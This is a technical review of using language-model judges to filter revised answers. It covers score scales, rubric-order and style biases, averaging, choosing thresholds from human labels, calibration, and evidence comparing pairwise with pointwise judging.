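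Judges also use the same scale differently. In *Judging What We Cannot Solve* (2026), a paper on research-level mathematics, GPT-OSS judges spread their scores over the range from 1 to 10, while Qwen3 judges put most of theirs near 10. Rewording the GPT-OSS judges' prompt moved the scores but barely changed the ranking of the solutions, with correlations above 0.9. The new wording would hardly affect a pairwise filter based on those rankings, but it could greatly change how many solutions a fixed threshold keeps.

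The choice of numerical scale also affects the scores. *Same Judgement, Different Scores* (2026) reports tests that changed only the scale and then converted the scores to a common range. One alternative scale lowered the average score by 7.5 points on Arena-Hard and 5.6 on a test of instruction following. A developer who replaces a five-point scale with a ten-point one therefore can't just double τ.

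Scoring one answer at a time keeps a judge from favoring the first or second answer, but the list of grades in the prompt also has an order. Xu, Hirasawa and colleagues (2026), in *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?*, tested six judges on rubrics that describe each grade. For a five-point rubric, they used ten orders, such as 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and 2, 3, 4, 5, 1, so that each grade appeared in every position twice. A judge that ignored the order would pick the grade in each position 20% of the time.

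On a set of news summaries, Gemma-3-27B picked the last grade in the list 31.4% of the time and the first 11.5%. GPT-OSS-20B favored the first grade, picking it 27.8% of the time and the last 16.8%. GPT-OSS-120B picked each position close to 20% of the time. If a prompt lists the grades from 1 to 5, Gemma-3-27B's bias raises scores and GPT-OSS-20B's lowers them.

Xu and colleagues also compared ten judgements in different orders with ten in the same order. Varying the order improved the correlation with human ratings in 8 of 12 comparisons, mainly for the judges with a strong bias. It raised GPT-OSS-20B's correlation by about 0.08. Part of this improvement comes from averaging different judgements, since repeating the same prompt at temperature 0 usually gives the same score. Random orders did about as well as the balanced set. For the judges that benefited, three orders gave about two-thirds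 of the improvement and five gave about 85%.

If one prompt asks for scores on several criteria, the order of the criteria can also affect the scores. The developer can vary the order or score each criterion in a separate call, but should settle on a procedure before choosing τ.

### Averaging over the judge's possible grades

A pipeline with access to the judge's probability for each grade can use the probability-weighted average grade instead of the most likely one, as Wang and colleagues do in *TrustJudge*.

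*Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* compares the two methods. The mean did better in 92 of 120 cases across four judges and several ways of asking for a judgement. The table shows how often two of the judges identified the preferred answer when they scored each answer separately on a nine-point scale, without written reasoning. A tie counts as half right.

| Judge | Benchmark | Most likely grade | Mean grade |
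|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | RewardBench | 84.0% | 88.0% |
| GPT-4o | MT-Bench | 80.5% | 83.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | RewardBench | 72.2% | 79.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | MT-Bench | 71.9% | 81.5% |

Nearly all of the improvement on RewardBench came from breaking ties. GPT-4o's most likely grades were equal for 17% of pairs, and comparing the means identified the right winner in 72% of those ties. For Llama-3.1-8B, the figures were 35% and 69%. Breaking ties directly helps the margin rule. The threshold rule benefits mainly because τ can fall between two whole grades, so the developer can accept some answers whose most likely grade is 8 and reject others.

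It is less certain that the mean gives a more accurate absolute score. Girrbach and colleagues compared scores with ratings from people and GPT-4. Mean grades correlated best with those ratings, at around 0.6 for the stronger judges, but ordinary grades on a ten-point scale correlated almost as well.

Using the mean grade can help less when the judge writes an explanation first, because the judge then tends to put nearly all its probability on one grade, which leaves the mean close to the most likely grade. With Llama-3.1-8B, the mean was right on 79.3% of RewardBench pairs without an explanation and 72.7% with one. With GPT-4o, it was right on 88.0% without and 87.4% with.

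The mean can also hide serious doubt. An answer that is certainly an 8 has the same mean as one that is equally likely to be a 6 or a 10. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* also tests a cautious version that subtracts a measure of how far the grade might fall below the mean, which lowers the second answer's score from 8 to about 6.6. The cautious version was at most slightly more accurate than the plain mean, but it suits a filter meant mainly to exclude bad answers.

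Some companies don't provide their models' probabilities, so Modrzejewski and Radzikowski asked the two Claude judges for ten grades per answer and averaged them. Either way, the developer has to choose τ again after switching from the most likely grade to the mean. With a threshold of 8, an answer with a 20% chance of a 7, a 70% chance of an 8 and a 10% chance of a 9 passes on its most likely grade but fails on its mean, which is 7.9.

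### Noise near the threshold

Suppose the threshold τ is 8 and repeated scores for the same answer vary with a standard deviation of 0.6, as they typically did in Yagubyan's tests. If the noise is normally distributed, an answer whose true score is 7.5 passes with probability 1 − Φ((8 − 7.5) / 0.6) = 1 − Φ(0.83), or about 20%. Averaging four independent scores reduces the standard deviation to 0.6 / √4 = 0.3 and the probability to 1 − Φ(1.67), or about 5%.

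| True quality | Passes with one score | Passes with the average of four |
|---|---|---|
| 7.0 | 5% | Less than 0.1% |
| 7.5 | 20% | 5% |
| 7.9 | 43% | 37% |
| 8.5 | 80% | 95% |

Averaging hardly helps with an answer worth 7.9, but misjudging it does little harm. To save calls, a pipeline can take the three extra scores only when the first is within a point of τ. An answer worth 7.5 will rarely pass on its first score alone, since it has only a 0.6% chance of scoring 9 or more.

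Noise is more likely to let a weak revision pass if the pipeline revises again after each rejection. If a model writes five revisions that are all worth 7.5, the chance that at least one passes is about 67% (1 − 0.8⁵) with single scores and about 22% if each score is an average of four. Each attempt is another chance at a lucky score, so a developer who allows many attempts needs to either average more scores per revision or set a higher τ.

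Averaging only removes errors that differ from one score to the next. If the judge scores long answers 0.7 points too high, a long answer worth 7.5 has an expected score of 8.2. It passes 63% of the time with one score, 75% with the average of four and 91% with the average of 16, so more averaging makes the mistake more likely. Scoring with several rubric orders can cancel a bias towards one position in the list, but not a preference for length. The developer needs evidence from outside the judge to find errors that persist across scores.

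### Choosing τ from human labels

The best source of that evidence is a sample of revisions that people have labelled acceptable or unacceptable. The sample should come from the pipeline itself, because a judge's accuracy depends on who wrote the text. In *RealMath-Eval* (Mao, Xu and colleagues, 2026), judges graded 224 solutions by high-school students and 224 by language models to the same problems. Gemini 3 Pro gave exactly the same grade as a human expert on 67.6% of the models' solutions but only 37.7% of the students'. Testing a judge on human-written examples could therefore misrepresent how well it filters model-written revisions.

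The people labelling the sample shouldn't see the judge's scores, and two of them should label some of the same revisions to show how often they disagree. The developer then scores each revision with the same judge, prompt and number of repeats that the filter will use. In this invented example, people have labelled 400 revisions.

| Score | Revisions | Acceptable | Share acceptable |
|---|---|---|---|
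| 9 to 10 | 100 | 95 | 95% |
| 8 to just under 9 | 120 | 102 | 85% |
| 7 to just under 8 | 100 | 65 | 65% |
| 6 to just under 7 | 50 | 20 | 40% |
| Below 6 | 30 | 3 | 10% |

The next step is to calculate and plot, for every possible τ, what share of revisions the filter would keep and what share of those would be acceptable. As τ rises, the share kept falls and the acceptable share usually rises.

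| τ | Share kept | Acceptable among those kept | Bad revisions kept | Good revisions rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 93% | 76% | 88 | 3 |
| 7 | 80% | 82% | 58 | 23 |
| 8 | 55% | 90% | 23 | 88 |
| 9 | 25% | 95% | 5 | 190 |

The best value of τ depends on how harmful each error is relative to the other, which the developer has to state. If keeping a bad revision is three times as harmful as rejecting a good one, the total harm is 3 × 23 + 88 = 157 at τ = 8, compared with 197 at τ = 7 and 205 at τ = 9, so 8 is the best choice in the table. The best choice is 7 if the two errors are equally harmful, and 9 if keeping a bad revision is ten times as harmful.

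If keeping a bad revision is C times as bad as losing a good one, a shortcut is to keep a group of revisions only when more than C / (C + 1) of them are acceptable. For C = 3 this is 75%, so the pipeline should keep revisions scoring between 8 and 9 (85% acceptable) and reject those between 7 and 8 (65%). A threshold of τ = 7 is therefore too low, even though 82% of all kept revisions would be acceptable, because the higher-scoring revisions raise that average.

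Rejecting a good revision does little harm if the pipeline keeps the original instead and the original is nearly as good. Dropping the prompt does more harm, because a high threshold τ mostly removes hard prompts.

The developer should then check each type of prompt separately. At τ = 8, the filter keeps 220 revisions, and 23 of them (about 10%) are bad. Suppose 180 of the revisions answer general questions, with 9 bad, and 40 answer safety questions, with 14 bad. The error rate is then 5% for general questions and 35% for safety questions. Shifts in scores between prompts can produce a gap like this. The safety prompts need a higher τ or a clearer rubric. They probably also need more labels, because with 14 errors in 40 revisions, the true rate could plausibly be from 22% to 50%.

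Small samples also make it hard to guarantee an error rate. *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (2026) describes a judge that gives no verdict when its uncertainty is above a threshold. The threshold is chosen using labelled data, so that the judge's error rate stays below a chosen level with a stated confidence. The same reasoning applies to τ. Suppose the developer wants 95% confidence that at most 10% of the kept revisions are bad. At τ = 9, 5 of 100 are bad, but if the true rate were 10%, a sample of 100 would contain five or fewer bad revisions 5.8% of the time. That is slightly more than the 5% allowed, so the evidence falls just short. Trying many values of τ and picking the best-looking one makes such lucky results more likely, so the developer should confirm the final choice on labelled revisions that weren't used to make it.

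### Converting scores to a human scale

A developer can keep one τ across judges by converting each judge's scores to a common scale. *Calibrating LLM Judges for Human and AI Conversations* (2026) recommends keeping a fixed set of human-scored examples and running each new judge on it. The conversion matches the judge's mean and standard deviation to those of the human scores. If the human scores have a mean of 6 and a standard deviation of 2, and the judge's have a mean of 8 and a standard deviation of 1, a judge's 9 becomes 6 + 2 × (9 − 8) / 1 = 8.

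Other methods allow a curved conversion from judge scores to human scores. *Quantiles, Not Points* (2026) matches percentiles, so the judge's 80th-percentile score becomes the 80th-percentile human score. *Who Judges the Judge?* (2025) uses isotonic regression, fitted separately for each judge on each dataset, to find the best-fitting conversion that never lowers the converted score as the judge's score rises. More flexible conversions need more human labels, and *A Finite-Calibration Regime Map for LLM Judge Panels* (2026) recommends checking on separate labels whether the extra complexity is justified.

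These conversions make scores easier to compare, but they don't make the judge better at telling good revisions from bad ones. If a conversion always gives a higher result for a higher score, a filter with τ converted the same way keeps the same revisions as before. Matching the distribution isn't evidence of accuracy either, since random scores can be rescaled to have the right mean and spread.

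A correction can change which revisions rank highest only if it uses something besides the score, such as the type of prompt or the length of the answer. *Bridging Human and LLM Judgments* (2025) includes such features in a statistical model of how judges differ from people. Such a model could remove the 0.7-point bonus for long answers in the earlier example if the human-labelled sample contains enough long answers to reveal it.

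### When to calibrate again

A threshold can stop working when the prompts change, even if the judge stays the same. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski set thresholds that kept 30% of answers on half of HelpSteer. The same thresholds kept 26% to 35% on the other half, but 46% to 60% on HelpSteer2 for five of the six reward models. Changing the judge, its prompt or the rubric can also move the scores, as described above. Changing the reviser can make the old error rates wrong, because the new one may write longer answers or make mistakes the judge doesn't detect.

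A falling pass rate may be the first sign of trouble. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) shows how to correct such rates using the judge's sensitivity, the share of good answers it passes, and its specificity, the share of bad answers it rejects. At τ = 8 in the example, these are 197 / 285 = 69% and 92 / 115 = 80%. If p is the share of revisions that pass, the estimated share that are truly acceptable is

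(p + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

In the labelled sample, p was 55% and the formula gives 71%, which matches the human labels. If p falls to 50% in a later batch, the estimate falls to 61%. The share of bad revisions among those kept then rises from about 10% to 16%, although τ hasn't changed. The calculation assumes the same sensitivity and specificity as before. A new reviser could easily change them, so the developer should also label a fresh sample.

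## Which kind of judgement is more accurate, and which is easier to mislead?

A judge usually finds the better of two answers more often by comparing them than by scoring them separately. But an appealing style can mislead the judge more easily in a comparison.

Nearly all the evidence comes from tests in which a judge scores both answers to a prompt and the higher score wins. These tests resemble the margin rule with a very small margin. They don't show whether a single score is a good reason to keep or reject an answer, as the threshold rule requires it to be.

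### The early case for comparison

Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning with Human Judgement*, first tried to correct their judges' scores. The judges gave some scores much more often than people did, so the team adjusted the judges' probabilities to match how often people used each score. This reduced the average error from 1.62 to 1.16 points on a set of stories but increased it from 0.78 to 0.86 on a set of news summaries. The team concluded that the judges had different standards from people, which this kind of adjustment can't fix.

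Their comparison method, Pairwise-Preference Search (PAIRS), sorts texts into small ranked groups and merges the groups by repeatedly comparing the top text in each. When the judge is unsure, one version of PAIRS keeps both possible orders and later drops the less likely one. With GPT-4-turbo as judge, the correlation with human ratings of coherence rose from 0.44 to 0.53 on the summaries and from 0.35 to 0.44 on the stories.

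Comparison did not always help. For the consistency of summaries, GPT-4-turbo's correlation barely changed (0.46 to 0.47) and GPT-3.5-turbo's fell from 0.49 to 0.45. People had given 86.7% of these summaries the top score for consistency, so most pairs did not differ. Comparing revisions with good originals may have the same problem.

### Style can reverse a comparison

*Pairwise or Pointwise?* (Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a change of style alone could make a losing answer win. The four judges were open Llama and Qwen models with 3 to 72 billion parameters. In comparisons, the judge could choose either answer or a tie, and the researchers combined its probabilities from showing the answers in both orders. In scoring, the judge rated each answer from 1 to 7, and the researchers averaged the possible scores, weighted by the judge's probability for each.

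The researchers began with pairs of answers from MT-Bench and recorded which one each judge preferred. Another model then rewrote the losing answer to be more assertive, wordier or more flattering, without changing the facts or correcting any mistakes. One question asks what position a runner is in after overtaking the person in second place. The original answer wrongly says first, and the assertive version says "unequivocally first".

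After the rewrite, the answer that had originally lost won about 35% of comparisons, but only about 9% of the time under separate scoring. The three styles had almost the same effect. Larger judges weren't consistently harder to mislead. In comparisons, the flip rate rose from 32.8% for the small Llama model to 37.8% for the large one, but fell from 38.0% to 32.3% between the small and large Qwen models.

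Not all of these flips are errors. Tripathi and colleagues measured changes from each judge's first verdict, which may have been wrong, and any rewording can change a close verdict. Some readers might also reasonably prefer a more confident or detailed answer.

Their severity experiment gives stronger evidence because each comparison has a right answer. They wrote prompts with three formatting rules that a program could check, such as replying in three paragraphs or including a keyword. One answer followed all the rules and the other broke one, two or three of them. The two large judges usually ranked the compliant answer higher with either method, especially when the other answer broke more rules.

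The researchers then made only the non-compliant answer more assertive. Comparisons became much less accurate, particularly when that answer broke one or two rules, while the accuracy of separate scoring hardly changed. The prompts had told the judges to consider only the formatting rules and ignore length.

### Are the scores robust or just coarse?

Tripathi and colleagues also tested pairs in which both answers followed every rule and differed only in style. Direct comparisons produced ties 2.4% to 7.3% of the time, while scoring gave the two answers identical scores 84.6% to 93.2% of the time. A tie is correct here, but the scale makes ties easy to reach because an answer that follows every rule should already get a 7, the maximum, so a judge biased toward an assertive tone can't score it any higher.

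Whole-number scores can also make flips rarer without making the judge less biased. Suppose the winner leads by 0 to 1 point in the judge's underlying ratings, with every gap equally likely, and an assertive tone adds 0.4 points to the loser's rating. If the judge compares the underlying ratings, the loser overtakes the winner in 40% of pairs. If it rounds each rating to a whole number first, the loser ends up strictly ahead in only 8% (0.4² / 2), because the two ratings must also fall on opposite sides of a rounding point.

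It is unclear how much of the difference between 35% and 9% this explains. Two different texts would rarely get identical probability-weighted averages, so the tie counts probably use whole or rounded scores. If the flip counts use the unrounded averages, rounding can't explain why flips were rarer.

*Louder, Longer, Livelier* (2026), a study of judges that listen to speech, shows that scores can miss a preference that appears in comparisons. One judge gave louder recordings exactly the same average score as normal ones but preferred the louder version in 59.1% of comparisons. Several judges also preferred speech with richer content when comparing, but did not consistently give it higher scores when rating recordings separately.

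But coarse scores can't explain the severity experiment, because the judge was right only if it ranked the compliant answer higher, so ties would have lowered its accuracy. Scoring stayed accurate because the assertive tone didn't make up for the broken rules. Coarse scores may explain some of the missing flips, but separate scoring also seems to keep the judge focused on the stated criterion.

### Scores can hide a real difference

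Landesberg studied pairs of answers in which one was usually better. The data included 5,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena, each with four ordinary answers and one deliberately bad one, and every answer had a reference score. GPT-5 rated the answers separately, using only about 20 of the 101 possible scores, and then compared pairs of them.

The main measure is *recovery*, the share of the possible gain that the judge's choices achieve:

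recovery = (quality of the judge's choices − quality of random choices) / (quality of the best choices − quality of random choices).

Suppose two answers are worth 0.9 and 0.7. Choosing at random averages 0.8. If the judge picks the better answer 80% of the time, its choices average 0.86, so recovery is (0.86 − 0.80) / (0.90 − 0.80) = 60%. When answers are compared in pairs, with the same quality gap in every pair, recovery is 2p − 1, where p is the judge's accuracy and a tie counts as half right.

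| On 7,000 matched pairs | Separate scores | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Ties | 59.8% | 3.9% |
| Accuracy when the judge named a winner | 75.2% | 81.1% |
| Accuracy with ties counted as half | 60.5% | 80.6% |
| Recovery | 21.1% | 61.2% |

Most of the improvement came from pairs that scoring had left tied. In 3,662 of these, one answer had a higher reference score. When GPT-5 compared the two answers in these pairs, it named a winner 97.9% of the time and was right 78.5% of the time. Its accuracy in comparisons ranged from 66.3% on the smallest quality gaps to 94.1% on the largest.

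Some features of the test made the results look better. In 500 of the 7,000 pairs, one answer was deliberately bad, and GPT-5 could easily reject it with either method. If both methods got all 500 right, removing those pairs would lower recovery to roughly 15% for scoring and 58% for comparison, so comparison would still have the advantage. The comparison prompt also told the judge to choose a winner unless the answers were indistinguishable, which helps explain why it declared so few ties.

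In *Spillover-Aware Multi-Value Steering for Pluralistic LLM Alignment* (2026), researchers adjusted a model to emphasize particular values more. The adjusted answers won 55% to 65% of comparisons on the chosen value, but their scores on a 0-to-10 scale were almost unrelated to the strength of the adjustment.

### Agreeing about prompts is easier than agreeing about answers

When Landesberg's judge had to choose the best of four answers by score, it chose correctly 31.6% of the time, compared with 25% by chance, and recovered only 21.0% of the possible gain. It seemed more accurate on a common measure, the correlation between its scores and the reference scores, which was 0.47 across all the ordinary answers.

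To see why, we can split each score into the average score for its prompt and the answer's difference from that average. Differences between prompts accounted for 74% of the variance in the judge's scores and 81% of the variance in the reference scores. Differences between answers to the same prompt accounted for the rest. Some prompts had better answers than others, and the judge could partly detect that.

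The correlation was only 0.27 among answers to the same prompt and, based on the variance shares, about 0.53 for prompt averages. Agreement about which prompts had better answers contributed about 0.41 of the overall correlation of 0.47, and agreement about which answer to a prompt was better contributed the other 0.06.

An original and its revision answer the same prompt, so choosing between them depends on the smaller, within-prompt part. The threshold rule uses both parts. It tends to favour prompts that already had good answers, and the judge's weakness within prompts strengthens that tendency. A developer can't tell from a correlation of 0.47 whether the judge will notice when a revision makes an answer worse.

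A better judge can reduce this problem while still scoring each answer separately. On 500 of the prompts, GPT-5.2's scores had a within-prompt correlation of 0.70 and recovered 69.4% of the possible gain, while Llama-3.3-70B's had a correlation of 0.23 and recovered 18.6%.

Breaking ties by averaging more scores helped less than comparison did. When Landesberg averaged five scores per answer from the original judge, the share of prompts with a tie for first place fell from 99% to 29%, but the judge's accuracy rose only from 48.4% to 51.4%. This suggests that comparison not only broke ties but also brought out differences that repeated scoring missed.

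### The gain is less certain with four answers

Comparison also did better in a first test with four answers to each of 3,741 prompts. It recovered 51.3% of the possible gain, while scoring recovered 20.7%. But the test was far from complete, because the judge had compared all six possible pairs of answers for only 0.02% of the prompts.

Landesberg then ran a stricter test with every pair.

| Judge | Prompts | Recovery from four scores | Recovery from six comparisons |
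|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 100 | 26.2% | 12.3% |
| GPT-5 | 40 | 79.8% | 68.6% |

Comparison did worse with both judges and used more than twice as many tokens. The samples are small, and GPT-5's 79.8% from scoring is so far above its 21.0% on the full set that the 40 prompts may not be typical. Still, the result shows that comparison's advantage on pairs doesn't automatically carry over to a larger set of candidates. A pipeline with one original and one revision is closer to the test on pairs, while a pipeline that writes several revisions and picks one is closer to the test with four answers.

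Comparison can also be more reliable for ranking whole models than for choosing single answers. In *Ask Which, Not How Good*, Anand (2026) estimated how reliably one judge could rank models given unlimited questions, on a scale where 1 is perfect. When judges gave scores, the limit on MT-Bench was between 0.600 and 0.798, depending on the judges included. More questions can't raise this limit because it comes from judges favouring different models. When judges compared answers in both orders, the limit was 0.986. This result could help a developer choose between two revisers, but it is weaker evidence about filtering single revisions.

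### Equal answers and unequal answers produce different errors

These results are compatible. A method that often ties will look accurate when two answers are equally good, because naming either the winner is an error. But every tie loses information when one answer is better, so a method that nearly always names a winner then has the advantage. Most of Tripathi and colleagues' evidence comes from changes of style that shouldn't matter, whereas Landesberg's pairs usually differed in quality.

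The judges and tasks also differed. Tripathi and colleagues used open models, mostly to check formatting rules or to detect a change of verdict. Landesberg used a stronger model to judge general quality. We therefore need tests that give the same judges both kinds of pairs.

Jeong, Park and colleagues (2024) did this in *The Comparative Trap*, using two test sets. One had 319 pairs of answers in which the worse answer looked attractive but failed to follow the instruction. The other had 1,131 human verdicts on ordinary MT-Bench answers. The table shows how often each judge agreed with people.

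| Judge | Misleading pairs, scored | Misleading pairs, compared | Ordinary pairs, scored | Ordinary pairs, compared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 52.4% | 36.1% | 51.6% | 60.7% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 78.1% | 68.0% | 61.7% | 67.2% |
| GPT-4 | 82.8% | 77.7% | 54.6% | 67.9% |
| GPT-4o | 87.8% | 85.9% | 52.3% | 69.4% |

Every judge was more accurate on the misleading pairs when it scored the answers and on the ordinary pairs when it compared them. Coarse scores probably explain part of the second result, because the researchers used whole-number scores for MT-Bench. On another set of ordinary answers, they used probability-weighted scores and allowed no ties. Comparison was still more accurate, but GPT-4o's two results were much closer, at 93.9% for comparison and 90.2% for scoring.

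When the judges chose the misleading answer, their explanations often identified its flaw. Jeong and colleagues read 100 explanations for wrong verdicts, and 64 correctly described what was wrong with the worse answer. In one case, the task was to give an example of artificial intelligence, and the judge chose a broad list of applications over a specific description of a robotic vacuum cleaner because the list covered more.

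PrePair, a proposed remedy, has the judge analyse each answer separately before comparing them. This raised GPT-4o-mini's accuracy on the misleading pairs from 68.0% to 78.1%, but lowered it on the ordinary pairs from 67.2% to 64.1%. GPT-4o's accuracy changed very little on either set. Separate analysis may therefore be most useful when the judge is weak and the revisions are likely to look better than they are.

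### Stronger judges can still fall for style

More recent models still have strong preferences for some kinds of presentation, although GPT-4o's results suggest that better judges might close the gap on misleading pairs. *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention* (Zhao, Wang and Chen, 2026) took 200 answers to factual questions and added source labels or other signs of evidence without changing the substance. GPT-5.5 preferred the version with the additions in 85.8% of comparisons, Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 50.9% and DeepSeek V4-Flash in 47.2%. Extra length did not explain the full effect.

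Telling the judge to ignore presentation removed most of this preference, but sometimes made it miss real differences. The researchers tested this on 100 pairs in which both answers reached the right conclusion, but one had citations and skipped or weakened a necessary step. Two people independently preferred the complete answer in 91 pairs. With a prompt that put correctness first, Claude Sonnet 4.6 chose the complete answer 71.5% of the time and DeepSeek V4-Flash 79.0%, and nearly all their other verdicts were ties. With the strictest prompt, GPT-5.5 chose it only 2.0% of the time.

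With the strict prompts, the judges could still recognise plain errors, choosing the correct answer at least 93% of the time when the other was wrong. The prompts mainly caused them to overlook differences in how complete the reasoning was.

Zhao and colleagues had more success with two calls. In the first, the model removed the citations and recorded the conclusion, the reasoning and any missing support. In the second, it compared the two records. The three judges then chose the complete answer 97% to 100% of the time. This method cost more than five times as much as a single comparison. The first call may also have done some of the judging by recording what was missing.

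Length can have a similar effect to citations. The judges Zarei and colleagues tested favoured longer first drafts, even though winners and losers differed by only 13 or 14 words on average. Tripathi and colleagues found that wordy rewrites flipped 35.2% of comparisons but 9.3% of verdicts based on scores. Landesberg, however, found that length had no systematic effect on the GPT-5 judge's errors. Because these findings differ, a developer should measure this bias with the judge and answers the pipeline will use.

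### Critiques encourage the styles that mislead judges

A light edit resembles the pairs of equal quality. If the reviser changes "throw it out" to "discard it immediately" in the rice answer, the advice is the same, but a judge comparing the two may reward the firmer tone. A substantive correction, such as reducing the time rice can sit out from six hours to two, is more like Landesberg's pairs, and a tie would discard an important improvement.

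A critique can also push the revision towards the styles that Tripathi and colleagues added on purpose. A reviser told that the original is vague may make it sound more certain. One told that it is incomplete may add length, and one told that its tone is cold may add praise. Some of these changes are improvements, but the reviser can make them without fixing the underlying problem. For example, it might replace "refrigerate rice within about two hours" with "rice is always safe for four hours", which sounds more confident but is dangerous.

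Suppose a filter judges 1,000 revisions, of which 500 are as good as their originals, 300 are better and 200 are worse. The rates for the better and worse revisions come from Landesberg's test, and the tie rates for the equal ones are close to those of Tripathi and colleagues. For the equal pairs, assume the revision wins 65% of comparisons because of its style and gets the higher score 8% of the time.

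| Revisions kept | By comparison | By the higher of two scores |
|---|---|---|
| No real change (of 500) | 325 | 40 |
| Improvements (of 300) | 234 | 90 |
| Regressions (of 200) | 36 | 20 |
| Total | 595 | 150 |

Comparison keeps far more of the improvements than scoring does, but more than half of the revisions it keeps are no better than the original. Scoring rejects most of the empty rewrites, but also most of the improvements. If the regressions also had a more appealing style, comparison would probably keep more than 36 of them.

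The right choice therefore depends on what the reviser usually does. The pairwise rule is more useful if most revisions fix clear errors, but it will mostly select for polish if most revisions polish answers that were already good. A developer can check this by showing people a sample of originals and revisions in pairs, without saying which is which, and asking them to pick the better answer or say there is no difference.

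### A fixed threshold doesn't have the same protection

A flip under scoring requires the rewritten answer to overtake another answer, whereas passing a threshold only requires it to reach τ. The 9% flip rate therefore doesn't mean that style would get only 9% of bad revisions past a threshold.

Rounding can hide a style bias when two scores are compared, but it doesn't stop the bias from moving answers across a fixed threshold. Suppose τ is 6, the judge rounds to whole numbers, and an assertive tone adds 0.4 points before rounding. An answer with an underlying rating of 5.2 would normally round to 5 and fail, but the assertive tone raises it to 5.6, which rounds to 6 and passes. The same happens to every answer with an underlying rating between 5.1 and 5.5. Without rounding, it would happen to every answer between 5.6 and 6.0, a range of the same width.

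Landesberg's results don't show how often a threshold keeps unacceptable answers either, because they measure choices between answers.

To measure how often style misleads a judge that uses a score threshold, a developer could take revisions that people have labelled unacceptable, make them more assertive, wordier or more flattering, and check that the errors are still there. The judge would then score both versions. If 10 of 100 unacceptable revisions passed before the rewrite and 25 passed after it, the change in style would have let through another 15. The developer could then apply the pairwise rule, comparing both versions of each revision with its original, to see which filter the style misleads more often.

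## What happened when models were trained on revisions kept by each rule?

Models have improved after training on revisions that beat their originals, and also after training on text that reached a fixed score. But the threshold experiments filtered first answers and web text, not revisions. No study found so far applies both rules to the same revisions and trains a model on each resulting set.

### Refine-n-Judge revises until a revision loses

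*Refine-n-Judge* is the clearest test of the pairwise rule. Cayir and colleagues use one model, such as Llama 3.3-70B, for every step. The model writes feedback on an answer, uses it to revise the answer, and then judges the two versions. To judge them, it scores each answer on accuracy, completeness, clarity, conciseness and relevance, adds up each answer's scores, and names a winner. Although this method uses scores, it is still a comparison because the model reads both answers together.

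If the revision wins, it replaces the current answer and the loop repeats. If it loses or seems about as good, the loop stops and the pipeline keeps the last accepted answer. The limit is ten rounds, but most of the 78,000 prompts from the TULU instruction dataset got only one or two revisions. The pipeline alternates whether the revision appears first or second to limit position bias. Each revision is compared only with the version before it, so the final answer could still be worse than the original even after a series of wins.

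To measure the judge's effect, Cayir and colleagues ran the same loop without it and used GPT-4 to compare the final answers. After one or two rounds, GPT-4 rated the answer from the loop with the judge better about half the time. This rose to as much as 72.5% with more rounds, because the loop without a judge kept rewriting answers that were already good. Its ninth revision beat its sixth only 40% of the time.

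Another comparison favors the judge even more, but it probably overstates the judge's benefit. The fifth revision beat the second 81% of the time with a judge and 33% without one. The unjudged pipeline revised every prompt five times, while the judged pipeline made a fifth revision only if the judge had accepted every earlier one, so the prompts that reached a fifth revision there were probably the ones with the most room for improvement.

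The judge was much less reliable near the end of a chain. Cayir and colleagues repeated each comparison ten times with the answers in random positions. The judge always preferred the first revision to the original, but its agreement with its earlier verdicts fell to 80% by the fourth revision. Agreement was close to 50% when it compared the last accepted answer with the revision it had rejected.

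The stopping point is therefore partly random. If the judge accepts an equally good revision half the time, the pipeline adds an average of one unnecessary revision before it stops (1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + …), and one chain in eight gets at least three. The final rejection is also poor evidence that the rejected revision was worse, which matters if a developer later uses the pair for preference training. Cayir and colleagues suggest having several judges vote or using a different model for the later revisions.

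### Models trained on the judged revisions

Cayir and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.1-8B and Llama 3.3-70B on the last accepted answers, and separate copies on the original TULU answers. Four judges then compared the resulting models.

| Judge | 8B model: wins for revised data | 70B model: wins for revised data |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 61.6% | 68.5% |
| Gemini | 64.2% | 69.2% |
| Claude | 62.1% | 70.9% |
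| Llama 3.3-70B | 69.3% | 72.1% |

The abstract gives a win rate of over 74%, which is higher than any of these results. Llama 3.3-70B favoured the revised data most strongly, perhaps because it recognised its own style.

The models trained on revisions also did better on three standard tests. AlpacaEval and AlpacaEval 2.0 measure how often a judge prefers a model's answers over a reference model's. Version 2.0 uses a stronger reference model and adjusts for length. MT-Bench scores answers from 1 to 10.

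| Model | Fine-tuning data | AlpacaEval | AlpacaEval 2.0 | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1-8B | None | 70.5% | 24.9% | 6.3 |
| Llama 3.1-8B | Original answers | 79.3% | 34.8% | 6.9 |
| Llama 3.1-8B | Judged revisions | 84.8% | 37.5% | 7.5 |
| Llama 3.3-70B | None | 85.1% | 39.4% | 8.2 |
| Llama 3.3-70B | Original answers | 88.2% | 51.7% | 8.4 |
| Llama 3.3-70B | Judged revisions | 90.5% | 54.3% | 8.6 |

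On AlpacaEval 2.0, training on the original answers raised the 8B model's result by 9.9 points, and using the revisions instead added another 2.7. That extra gain can't all be attributed to the filter, because if the 70B model wrote the revisions, the 8B model was also learning from a stronger writer, which might have helped without any filter. Cayir and colleagues didn't train a model on unfiltered revisions, so the results don't separate the effects of revising and judging. They also didn't train one on revisions that passed a score threshold.

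### Two experiments that varied the filter

Selecting revisions for relative improvement is older than *Refine-n-Judge*. Welleck, Lu and colleagues (2022), in *Generating Sequences by Learning to Self-Correct*, trained a separate model, the corrector, to read a draft and rewrite it. They collected many outputs for each prompt and gave each one a value v. A draft y and a rewrite y′ became a training pair only if v(y′) > v(y). They then sampled pairs with probability proportional to

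exp(α(v(y′) − v(y)) + β s(y, y′)),

where s measures how similar the two texts are, and α and β control how much improvement and similarity count. The corrector therefore learned mostly from large improvements that changed little of the text.

Removing the requirement that v rise made the corrector much worse. In one test, a small model wrote programs to solve arithmetic problems, and 49.0% gave the right answer. A corrector that rewrote only the wrong programs raised this to 78.2%, but a corrector trained without the requirement reached only 62.4%. In another test, the model had to write a sentence containing a given set of words. It included 91.4% of the words without a corrector, 94.6% with the full corrector, and 91.8% with the corrector trained on any pair.

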